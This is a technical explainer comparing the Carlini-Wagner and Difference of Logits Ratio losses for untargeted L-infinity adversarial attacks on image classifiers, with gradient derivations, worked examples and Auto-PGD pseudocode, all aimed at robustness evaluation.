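# Untargeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers: the Difference of Logits Ratio loss and the Carlini-Wagner loss compared

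## What an untargeted attack is and how its strength is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is an image classifier, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. An untargeted attack is a procedure for finding such a change when any wrong label will do. Most untargeted attacks compute a single number, the loss, from the classifier's output scores and adjust the image to increase it.

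An untargeted attack can use one of several losses. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the true class. The Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss, proposed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), divides that difference by a second difference between scores. Anyone who tests a classifier for robustness has to choose one or use more computation to run both.

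### Images, logits and decisions

A classifier receives an image as a vector of numbers. A grey-scale image of h by w pixels has hw entries, one for each pixel's intensity. A colour image has 3hw entries, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour images in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 3,072 entries.

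The classifier is a function that takes this vector x and returns K real numbers, one for each class. These raw scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the classifier's decision is the class with the largest one. A further function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 3, 2 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the logits and the probabilities give the same decision. The choice between them still matters for an attack because their gradients differ.

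### The threat model

The claim that a classifier can be fooled is testable only once someone specifies what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every evaluation include a threat model that describes the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An untargeted attack tries to make the classifier output any label other than the true class y. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class t, and a multi-target attack repeats this for several classes and keeps any success. Carlini and Wagner regarded an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image, so they left it out of their study.

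The attacker's capability is a limit on how far the image may move. Under an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$, no single entry of the vector may change by more than $\epsilon$, though all of them may change at once:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

The usual budgets differ between datasets. Multiplying by 255 turns each into grey levels.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual $\epsilon$ | Grey levels out of 255 |
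|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Small colour pictures, 10 or 100 classes | 8/255 | 8 |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 4 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey scale, 10 classes | 0.3 | 76.5, so 76 whole levels |

Some CIFAR-10 papers use 0.031 instead of 8/255. That is 7.9 grey levels rather than 8, which is nearly the same, but Croce and Hein list the models from those papers separately. The MNIST budget is much larger than the others and not far from 0.5. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can make any image uniformly grey.

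Strictly speaking, an attacked image should consist of whole grey levels. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations are so small that rounding can undo them, so they round their results and then run a small search to restore any attack that rounding has broken. Croce and Hein define the problem on the continuous range from 0 to 1.

The comparison of CW and DLR assumes a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the architecture and every parameter and can therefore compute gradients. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They acknowledge that real attackers do not respect the L-infinity budget, but argue that it makes experiments well defined and that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser rules as well.

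### Why the attack needs a surrogate loss

Put together, the attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_i z_i(x') \neq y\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \;\; x' \in [0,1]^d$$

where the bold 1 stands for a function that equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right, and d is the number of entries in the image. Brute force is out of the question. With a budget of 8 grey levels each entry can take up to 17 values, which for a CIFAR-10 image makes as many as $17^{3072}$ candidates, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

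Gradients do not help with this objective either. It is 0 at every correctly classified image and jumps to 1 at the decision boundary. Its gradient is zero away from the boundary, so it gives an attacker no direction in which to change the image. Attackers therefore use a surrogate loss, which varies smoothly with the image and tends to be high where the classifier errs.

The default surrogate is cross-entropy (CE), which is also the usual loss for training classifiers:

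$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

In the three-class example above, if the first class is the true one, the cross-entropy is −log 0.705, or about 0.35. It rises as the probability of the true class falls.

Maximising cross-entropy does not always lead an attacker to a misclassified image. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) constructs a case where a correctly classified image has a higher cross-entropy than a misclassified one. With ten classes, suppose that at image A the true class has probability 0.11, one other class has 0.09 and the remaining eight have 0.10 each. The classifier is barely right, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. At image B the true class has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51, so the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who can reach both images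 and maximises cross-entropy will choose A and report that the attack failed.

If the cross-entropy is below log 2 (0.69), the true class has more than half the probability, so the classifier must be right. If it is above log K (2.30 for ten classes), the true class has less than an equal share, so the classifier must be wrong. Between these values the classifier may be right or wrong, and both A and B fall in this range.

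Robey and colleagues then prove that the CW loss, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, has no such gap. If its maximum over all allowed images is positive, the image that attains it is adversarial; otherwise, no adversarial image exists within the budget. DLR divides the CW loss by a positive difference between logits, so it has the same sign and the same reasoning applies.

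I would not rely too heavily on this argument against cross-entropy, because it concerns the global maximum. Gradient steps on a neural network find local maxima, and an attack may work better with an imperfect loss that is easy to increase than with a perfect loss on which it gets stuck. The theorem also does not distinguish CW from DLR, so any difference between them has to come from where their gradients lead during the attack.

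### Robust accuracy

The standard measure of an attack's success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. For a given classifier, a lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. Anyone can verify a success by checking that the altered image lies within the budget and that the classifier mislabels it. But a failure can mean either that no such image exists or that the search was too weak to find one. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

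How loose can the bound be? Mądry and colleagues provide an early illustration. They popularised adversarial training, in which one trains the classifier on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. Formally, training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and δ for the change to the image. The inner maximisation is the attack. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 56.1% after an attack of one gradient step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the allowed set after each, reduced accuracy to 50.0% after 7 steps and 45.8% after 20. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 89.3% after twenty runs of 100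 steps from different random starts, which took fifty times the computation. The network for each dataset was the same throughout, so robust accuracy reveals little about the attack's loss unless the number of steps and restarts is also reported.

Later attacks lowered many published robust accuracies further. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their ensemble of four attacks, on 49 classifiers without random components. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. These models are no longer the strongest, but robust accuracy measured with an attack is still only an upper bound on the true value.

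The other way to measure robustness is to prove that no adversarial image exists, which gives a lower bound. Proofs are much harder to obtain, but both bounds are occasionally available. For one MNIST classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020), Croce and Hein report 93.96% accuracy after AutoAttack and a verified lower bound of 93.32%. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, and few classifiers have bounds as close as this gap of 0.64 points, or 64 of MNIST's 10,000 test images.

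### Gradient masking

The worst overestimates tend to come from gradient masking, where a classifier's gradients are useless to an attacker, for example because they are zero or point in unhelpful directions, even though adversarial images exist nearby. Carlini and colleagues stress that gradient masking makes gradient-based attacks fail without making the set of adversarial images any smaller.

The classic example is defensive distillation, a training method whose inventors reported that it cut attacks' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the logits so large that the softmax saturated and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. They switched to a loss on the logits and found adversarial images for every test image they tried, with little more distortion than undefended networks required.

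Masking makes the choice of loss very important. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) that had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% when they attacked it by maximising cross-entropy, which would make it one of the most robust classifiers of its day. Its robust accuracy fell to 40.22% under their full ensemble of attacks.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack is not the Carlini-Wagner loss

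The name "CW" refers to two different things, and confusing them makes tables of results hard to interpret.

The original attack has no fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change δ that would make the classifier choose a target class t, by solving

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

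The first term penalises the size of the change, measured by the distance p denotes. The second falls until the target class leads all the others by κ, which Carlini and Wagner normally set to 0. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker has to search for a good value. When Carlini and Wagner compared candidate objectives, they ran 20 rounds of that search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, or 200,000 steps per attack. PGD typically takes between 20 and a few hundred steps.

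In the L-infinity version, the norm depends only on the largest entry of δ, so gradient descent reduces that entry while another grows, then does the reverse, and makes no progress. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every entry above a threshold τ. They started τ at 1 and cut it by a tenth each time all entries were below it. Such an attack is naturally scored by the average size of the changes it needs, rather than by robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

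Most L-infinity tables use only the loss f from the original Carlini-Wagner attack. Mądry and colleagues state that their "CW" rows come from optimising this loss with PGD inside the usual budget. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the clearer name PGDCW for this combination, and PGDLR for PGD on the DLR loss. In the untargeted form, the true class replaces the target and the sign flips, so the attacker maximises the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit.

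By this measure, CW did worse in early tests than its reputation suggests. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, 40 steps of PGD left a robust accuracy of 94.0% with the CW loss and 93.2% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with CW and 45.8% after only 20 with cross-entropy. These results show that CW is not automatically stronger, but they are thin evidence about classifiers in general, because both networks had been trained against PGD on cross-entropy and neither showed obvious gradient masking.

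Two "CW" columns can also be incomparable if one computes the margin on logits and the other on softmax probabilities. Carlini and Wagner tested both versions, among seven candidate objectives, in targeted attacks on MNIST that penalised Euclidean distance. With randomly chosen targets and the same treatment of the pixel limits, attacks using the logit margin always succeeded, while those using the probability margin succeeded in 44% of cases.

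## The two losses on paper: formulas, gradients and worked examples

Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a function f that is zero or negative when the classifier outputs the target class t and positive otherwise. They tested each of seven candidates on 1,000 random instances and chose the logit margin based on the results. The figures below are for MNIST with random targets, and the mean change covers successful attacks only.

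| Candidate objective | Mean Euclidean change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| Probability margin, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| Probability margin, softplus | 3.47 | 44% |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability, cut off at zero | 4.03 | 55% |
| A logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Logit margin, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
| Logit margin, softplus | 3.53 | 100% |

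Softplus is log(1 + e^v), a smooth version of max(v, 0). The exact form of the fifth candidate is unclear, because the printed formula takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. Among the four candidates that always succeeded, the logit margin with a cut-off needed the smallest changes to the image. Cross-entropy, which earlier papers had mostly recommended, needed changes about 25% larger.

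Carlini and Wagner explain the gap by the difficulty of choosing the constant c, which weights the objective against the size of the change to the image. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so the target's probability stays close to zero for much of the way and then climbs steeply. The gradient of their cross-entropy objective averaged $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the adversarial example. Because the gradient grows by a factor of about 500,000, no single c suits the whole attack. The margin between two logits keeps a fairly steady slope when both logits change linearly.

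This explanation does not apply to attacks with an L-infinity budget, which have no c. PGD under such a budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the length of the gradient does not matter unless it rounds to zero. The 2016 experiment is a good reason to use logits in an attack that penalises distance, but it is weak evidence for using the CW loss in PGD.

### The untargeted CW loss

The untargeted loss that bears Carlini and Wagner's name is a later adaptation. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks, obtains it by exchanging the target for the true class y and reversing the difference:

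$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x') + \kappa,\; 0\Big)$$

This function is zero when some wrong class scores at least κ higher than the true class, where κ is the confidence parameter from the original attack. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) gives the same function shifted down by κ, which does not change the gradient.

Two more changes turn this into a loss for a fixed budget. The penalty on distance disappears, because PGD already returns the image to the allowed set after each step. The cut-off disappears as well, so that the gradient does not become zero when the lead reaches κ. Reversing the sign, so that the attacker maximises instead of minimising, leaves

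$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

With logits of (3, 2, 0) and the first class true, the CW loss is 2 − 3 = −1. The loss is negative while the image is correctly classified, zero on the decision boundary and positive once it is misclassified. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) lists it, under the name "margin loss", among the surrogates that regular PGD attacks use.

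### The DLR loss

Croce and Hein objected that the CW loss depends on the scale of the logits. If someone multiplies every logit by 10, the classifier makes exactly the same decisions but the CW loss becomes ten times as large. In 2020 they proposed dividing by another difference of logits, so that any common factor cancels:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

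Here π orders all the classes, including the true one, from the largest logit to the smallest. The denominator is the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit.

The denominator has to be a difference between logits because, if it were a single logit, adding the same constant to every logit would change the loss. The difference has to use the third-largest logit rather than the second-largest because, for a correctly classified image, the gap between the largest and second-largest logits is the numerator with its sign reversed. Dividing by that gap would give −1 for every such image and leave the attacker nothing to maximise.

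Suppose that the classifier is right and that the sorted logits are $z_1 \ge z_2 \ge z_3$, with $z_1$ belonging to the true class. Define

$$r = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

Then DLR = −r. The runner-up's logit lies between those of the first and third classes, so r is between 0 and 1 and DLR is between −1 and 0. DLR equals −1 when the runner-up and third class have equal logits and the true class has a higher one. It rises to 0 as the runner-up's logit approaches the true class's. For logits of (3, 2, 0), r is 1/3 and DLR is about −0.33.

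Croce and Hein argue that the denominator helps the attack by favouring points where the runner-up's logit is close to the true class's and well above the third-largest logit. They say this biases the search towards changing the decision. Whether an individual step has this effect depends on the gradient.

### What each gradient does to the logits

Let $\nabla z_i$ be the gradient of logit i with respect to the pixels, which is the direction in which $z_i$ grows fastest. The gradient of the CW loss is simply

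$$\nabla \mathrm{CW} = \nabla z_2 - \nabla z_1$$

For DLR, the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{1}{z_1 - z_3}\Big[(\nabla z_2 - \nabla z_1) + r(\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_3)\Big]$$

The first bracketed term is the CW gradient. The second widens the gap between the first and third logits, because a larger denominator also brings DLR closer to zero. Collecting the terms for each class gives

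$$\nabla \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{1}{z_1 - z_3}\Big[\nabla z_2 - (1-r)\nabla z_1 - r\nabla z_3\Big]$$

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent expression. The positive factor in front does not change the sign of any entry, so only the bracket affects a PGD step. The two losses therefore differ in how much weight they give to lowering the true class's logit.

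| Logits (true class first) | r | Weight on true class | Weight on runner-up | Weight on third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, any logits | – | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| DLR, (4, 3.9, 0) | 0.025 | −0.975 | +1 | −0.025 |
| DLR, (4, 2, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| DLR, (4, 0.1, 0) | 0.975 | −0.025 | +1 | −0.975 |

Close to the decision boundary, the first two logits are nearly equal. If the third class is well behind, r is small and DLR gives almost the same direction as CW, so the choice of loss makes little difference to the next step. When the second and third classes are close together and far behind the true class, r is close to 1. DLR then puts almost all of its downward weight on the third class rather than the true class, even though the attack succeeds only when the true class no longer has the highest logit.

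Maximising cross-entropy raises the logits of both the runner-up and the third class, while maximising DLR raises the runner-up's and lowers the third's. At logits of (3, 2, 0), the cross-entropy gradient has weights of about −0.295 on the true class, +0.259 on the runner-up and +0.035 on the third class. Every wrong class gets a positive weight equal to its probability. The DLR weights at the same logits are −0.67, +1 and −0.33.

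Xie and colleagues write that DLR is close to the margin loss but explores targets other than the runner-up. This needs qualifying. While the classifier is still right, the third class has a weight of −r, which is never positive, so the attack moves away from that class rather than exploring it as a target.

The difference matters most when two wrong classes are almost tied. If the runner-up and third class swap places, the CW direction changes from $\nabla z_2 - \nabla z_1$ to $\nabla z_3 - \nabla z_1$. Both directions include $-\nabla z_1$, which lowers the true class's logit. The DLR direction changes from approximately $\nabla z_2 - \nabla z_3$ to its exact opposite. A DLR attack near such a tie therefore increases the lead of whichever wrong class is ahead, which is unhelpful if the other one would have been easier to reach.

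Xie and colleagues also point out that adding the log probability of the runner-up to the untargeted cross-entropy gives exactly the CW loss, $z_2 - z_1$, because the softmax denominators cancel. CW is thus the sum of an objective that pushes away from the true class and one that pulls towards the runner-up, without the softmax that makes the gradient of cross-entropy vanish on very confident classifiers.

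### How each loss can rise without progress

An attacker wants to bring the image closer to a wrong label, but each loss can also increase in other ways. Two possible moves from logits of (4, 2, 0) show this.

| Logits | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0), start | −2 | −0.5 |
| (2, 1, 0), all logits halved | −1 | −0.5 |
| (4, 2, −4), third logit lowered | −2 | −0.25 |

The first move halves every logit. CW improves from −2 to −1, but DLR stays at −0.5 because the relative positions of the three classes are unchanged. The second move changes only the third class's logit. CW stays at −2 because the true class still leads the runner-up by the same amount, while DLR improves from −0.5 to −0.25.

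Whether the halved margin counts as progress depends on what happens to the gradient. If the margin were exactly linear in the pixels, the smallest L-infinity change that reaches the boundary with the runner-up would be

$$\frac{z_1 - z_2}{\|\nabla z_2 - \nabla z_1\|_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. When the logits and their gradients both shrink by half, this distance stays the same and the attacker has gained nothing. When the logits shrink but the gradients do not, the distance has halved and CW is right to register an improvement. The logits alone cannot distinguish these cases.

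The second move also weakens Croce and Hein's argument for the denominator. Their description is correct for the end of a successful attack, because DLR can reach zero only if the gap between the first two classes closes. Earlier in the attack, widening the gap between the first and third classes also raises the loss, and the optimiser will do that when it is easier.

Some mismatch of this kind is unavoidable for any smooth loss. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a loss always puts classifiers in the same order as their true robust error only if it is a positive multiple of the yes-or-no error, plus an optional constant for each label. A loss that can guide an attack from a correctly classified image must vary among correctly classified images, and this variation need not match the distance to an error.

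Le and colleagues also prove that, for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy, DLR and CW, a classifier that fails on almost every image within the budget can have a lower worst-case average loss than one that never fails. For example, suppose that after the best attack under the CW loss, one classifier is right on all of 100 images, with a loss of −0.1 on each. Another is wrong on 99 images, with a loss of 0.01 on each, but right on one, with a loss of −100. The average losses are −0.1 and about −0.99, so the second classifier looks more robust by average loss.

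DLR's floor of −1 limits how much a single confident image can distort an average, but does not eliminate the distortion. However, these theorems concern the ranking of classifiers and do not predict which loss will find more adversarial images on a given classifier. The outcome of an attack on a single image depends on whether the optimiser encounters the false improvements.

### Shifts and scale factors

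Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes neither loss, even if the number differs between images, because the weights in each gradient add up to zero. The weights are −1 and +1 for CW, and −(1 − r), +1 and −r for DLR.

Multiplying every logit by a positive constant α leaves DLR unchanged. It multiplies the CW loss and its gradient by α, but the gradient's direction stays the same. PGD with sign steps would therefore visit the same images whatever the value of α, provided that the arithmetic is exact.

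Croce and Hein say that an extreme rescaling could in principle cause gradient masking for CW. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) goes further and says they observed severe failures of CW from this cause on models with exceptionally large logits. A constant factor can have that effect on PGD only through floating-point rounding. If CW fails on a classifier with large logits and rounding is not the cause, the failure must come from something other than the constant factor.

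A factor that depends on the image can mislead CW even in exact arithmetic. Suppose that the logits are $z_i(x) = s(x)\,u_i(x)$, where s(x) is a positive scale factor and the scores $u_i$ determine the class. The factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of DLR and cancels at every image, so the gradient of DLR is the same as if s did not exist. The CW gradient is

$$\nabla \mathrm{CW} = s\,(\nabla u_2 - \nabla u_1) - (u_1 - u_2)\nabla s$$

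The first term moves the image towards the boundary. The second reduces the scale, which makes the classifier less confident without changing its decision. The second term generally turns the CW gradient away from the direction it would have if the scale were constant. Its influence is greatest when the true class has a large lead, and it disappears at the boundary, where $u_1 = u_2$.

An invented one-pixel example shows how this can defeat a CW attack. Let d be the change to the pixel, with a budget of 0.6 and no other limits on the pixel's value. The scores are (1 − 2d, 0, −1), and the scale factor is $e^{3d}$. The first class is the correct one, so the image is misclassified when d exceeds 0.5.

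At d = 0 the logits are (1, 0, −1). The CW loss is $-e^{3d}(1-2d)$, and its slope is $-e^{3d}(1-6d)$, which equals −1 at d = 0. An attack that increases CW therefore decreases d until it reaches −0.6, the edge of the budget. The slope is still negative there, so further steps leave the image where it is. The logits are now about (0.36, 0, −0.17). CW has risen from −1 to −0.36, but the image is farther from the boundary in terms of d.

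DLR does not contain the scale factor. While the classifier is correct, the loss equals −(1 − 2d)/(2 − 2d), and its slope at the starting point is +0.5. One full step therefore increases d to 0.6, where the logits are about (−1.21, 0, −6.05) and the classifier predicts the second class. With a random starting point, the CW attack would succeed only if that point fell above d = 1/6, which happens about 36% of the time.

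The example proves that DLR's invariance can be useful, but it doesn't show how often a trained network behaves this way. The scale factor here changes very quickly, about 37-fold between the two ends of the budget.

Croce and Hein describe DLR as having the same degrees of freedom as the classifier's decision. The claim holds for shifts and positive scaling of the logits, which change neither, but many other transformations change DLR without changing the decision. For instance, squaring the logits (4, 2, 0) gives (16, 4, 0), which keeps the order of the classes but lowers DLR from −0.5 to −0.75. The probability margin, which applies the softmax before taking the difference, also respects the order of the classes but has a different gradient.

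### A two-pixel example where CW is faster

DLR's additional term can also slow an attack down. Take a linear classifier with three classes and an image with two pixels, again made for illustration and with no limits on pixel values apart from the budget. If the attacker changes the pixels by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the logits are

$$z_1 = 1 + d_1 + d_2, \qquad z_2 = 0, \qquad z_3 = -0.25 - d_1 + d_2$$

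The first class is the true class, and neither pixel may change by more than 0.6. The gradients of the three logits are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, 1), and are the same everywhere because the classifier is linear.

The CW gradient is (0, 0) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1). A full step of 0.6 along its sign lowers both pixels and reduces the true class's logit from 1 to −0.2. The runner-up's logit is still 0, so the predicted label changes after one step.

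For DLR, r is (1 − 0)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The bracket in its gradient is

$$(0,0) - 0.2\,(1,1) - 0.8\,(-1,1) = (0.6,\,-1)$$

The signs now differ, so a full step raises the first pixel and lowers the second. The two changes cancel in the true logit, which stays at 1. Only the third logit changes, dropping from −0.25 to −1.45.

| Stage | Change to the pixels | Logits | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
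| Start | (0, 0) | (1, 0, −0.25) | −1 | −0.80 |
| After one CW step | (−0.6, −0.6) | (−0.2, 0, −0.25) | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| After one DLR step | (0.6, −0.6) | (1, 0, −1.45) | −1 | −0.41 |
| After two DLR steps | (−0.6, −0.6) | (−0.2, 0, −0.25) | 0.2 | 0.80 |

The first DLR step improves the loss from −0.80 to −0.41 without reducing the true class's lead. But it lowers r to about 0.41, which restores most of the weight on the true class. The new bracket is about (−0.18, −1), so both signs are negative. To flip the label with the second step, the attacker has to move the first pixel from +0.6 to −0.6, a step of 1.2, or twice the budget. The same step would take the second pixel to −1.8, and projection returns it to −0.6.

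The size of the second step affects when the label flips. With another step of 0.6, the first pixel only gets back to 0, the true class still leads by 0.4, and the label flips at the third step. Croce and Hein's algorithm starts with a step of twice the budget, but it also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement. In this example, momentum leaves the true class ahead by 0.25 after the second step, so the label again flips at the third.

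DLR moves the first pixel in the wrong direction only because the third class's logit is close to the runner-up's. The first entry of the bracket is 2r − 1, which is positive when r is above 0.5. If the third logit had started at −2 instead of −0.25, r would have been 1/3, both signs would have been negative, and DLR would have flipped the label in one step, as CW did.

A linear classifier also suits CW because the true class's lead over the runner-up is a linear function of the pixels. A full sign step from the original image therefore reduces that lead as much as the budget allows. CW can still fail to find an adversarial image if only a different wrong class can overtake the true class within the budget. On a nonlinear network, even the direction towards the runner-up changes as the image changes.

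### Where DLR stops working

DLR requires at least three classes, while CW also works with two. A two-class classifier has no third logit, and using the second in its place would make the loss −1 on every correctly classified image and +1 on every misclassified one, so the gradient would be zero in both cases. DLR is also undefined when the three largest logits are equal, because its denominator is then zero.

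After the predicted label has flipped, DLR's behaviour changes again and depends on the rank of the true class, which is listed first in these examples. With logits of (2, 3, 0), the true class ranks second and DLR is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or about 0.33. With logits of (0, 3, 2), it ranks third, so the numerator and denominator are the same and DLR equals 1. Lowering the true logit further to −5 raises CW from 3 to 8 but leaves DLR at exactly 1. DLR's gradient is zero while the true class ranks third, so a sign step does not change the image. If there are more classes and the true one falls to fourth place or lower, DLR rises above 1 and its gradient is no longer zero.

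This flat region does not reduce the success rate of an ordinary untargeted attack, because an image whose true class ranks third is already misclassified. It matters more to an attacker who wants a confident error. Carlini and Wagner used κ, which sets the wrong class's lead in logits, to produce adversarial images that would also fool a second network. Between two MNIST models, each trained on half of the data, nearly all such images transferred once κ reached about 20. When the second model had undergone defensive distillation, κ had to reach 40. CW can keep increasing this lead, whereas DLR discards the scale of the logits and can stop changing once the true class reaches third place.

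With the ordinary DLR denominator, the loss for a targeted attack would be flat whenever the true class ranked first and the target class third. The denominator would then equal the gap the attacker still has to close, so the loss would stay at −1 whatever the size of the gap. Croce and Hein's targeted version of DLR avoids this by replacing the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth largest, so it needs at least four classes.

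## How the losses are maximised: PGD, momentum and Auto-PGD

An attack usually takes many steps, and the rule for taking them can affect the result as much as the choice of loss. Croce and Hein attacked the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues using PGD on the CW loss with steps of ε/4, and measured 45.82% robust accuracy. Switching to DLR raised this to 46.30%, while keeping CW and lengthening the steps to 2ε raised it to 47.47%. A fair comparison of CW and DLR therefore has to use the same optimiser for both.

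### The PGD update

Under an L-infinity budget, PGD repeats one update:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x^{(k)})\big)\Big)$$

Here L is the loss, η is the step size, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by the same amount, η. The projection P then clips each value twice, first to within ε of the original and then to the valid range from 0 to 1. If ε is 8 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel value of 100 can range from 92 to 108, but a value of 3 can range only from 0 to 11.

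The sign gives the steepest direction because the budget limits each pixel value separately. Write g for the gradient and d for the step. To first order, the loss rises by the sum of the products $g_i d_i$, and if no entry of d may exceed η in size, then

$$\sum_i g_i d_i \;\le\; \eta \sum_i |g_i|$$

The two sides are equal when every $d_i$ is η times the sign of $g_i$. Each pixel value can move by up to η however far the others move, so the loss rises most when they all move by the full η. For a gradient of (3, −0.1) and η = 1, the sign step is (1, −1) and raises the loss by 3.1. A step along the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is 1, raises it by about 3.003. The difference is tiny here, but an image has thousands of entries, and the contributions from the small ones add up.

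This argument holds only where the loss is close to linear, and a step of 2ε spans a pixel's whole allowed range. Since PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, CW and DLR produce the same step from a given image unless their gradients differ in sign at some pixel.

PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget, and a restart repeats the run from another one. In Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, each APGD restart attacks only the images still classified correctly after earlier runs. A step takes about the same time with CW as with DLR, because the network's forward and backward passes take up nearly all of it. Attacks with equal numbers of steps and restarts therefore use about the same amount of computation.

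### Auto-PGD line by line

Croce and Hein criticised PGD with a fixed step size because its result depends heavily on that size, it follows the same procedure whether it runs for 20 steps or 1,000, and it doesn't adapt when the loss stops rising. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) keeps the sign step and adds momentum and a rule for shrinking the step size. The pseudocode below uses the CW loss. Switching to DLR or cross-entropy changes only the line that defines the loss.

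```
INPUT: original image x0, true class y, budget eps, number of steps N

loss(x) = (largest wrong-class logit at x) - (logit of y at x)    <- replaceable

clip(x) = x with each entry limited to [x0 - eps, x0 + eps], then to [0, 1]

x      = clip(x0 + random noise between -eps and eps)
x_prev = x
best   = x
step   = 2 * eps

for k = 1 to N:
    a      = 1 if k is 1, otherwise 0.75
    z      = clip(x + step * sign(gradient of loss at x))
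    x_new  = clip(x + a * (z - x) + (1 - a) * (x - x_prev))
    x_prev = x
    x      = x_new

    if x has a wrong label: save x as a success
    if loss(x) > loss(best): best = x

    if k is a checkpoint:
        condition 1: fewer than 75% of the steps since the last
                     checkpoint raised the loss
        condition 2: the last checkpoint left the step size alone, and
                     loss(best) has not risen since then
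        if condition 1 or condition 2 holds:
            step = step / 2
            x    = best
```

The initial step of 2ε can move any pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Croce and Hein wanted the early steps to explore the whole allowed set and the later ones to refine the best image found.

Momentum moderates these jumps. APGD moves the image by 75% of the clipped gradient step plus 25% of the previous movement. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 with a budget of 8, and the first step lowers it to 92. If the gradient then changes sign, PGD without momentum would raise it to 108. APGD adds 75% of that 16-level rise and 25% of the earlier 8-level fall, which gives 92 + 12 − 2 = 102. The first step uses no momentum because there is no earlier movement.

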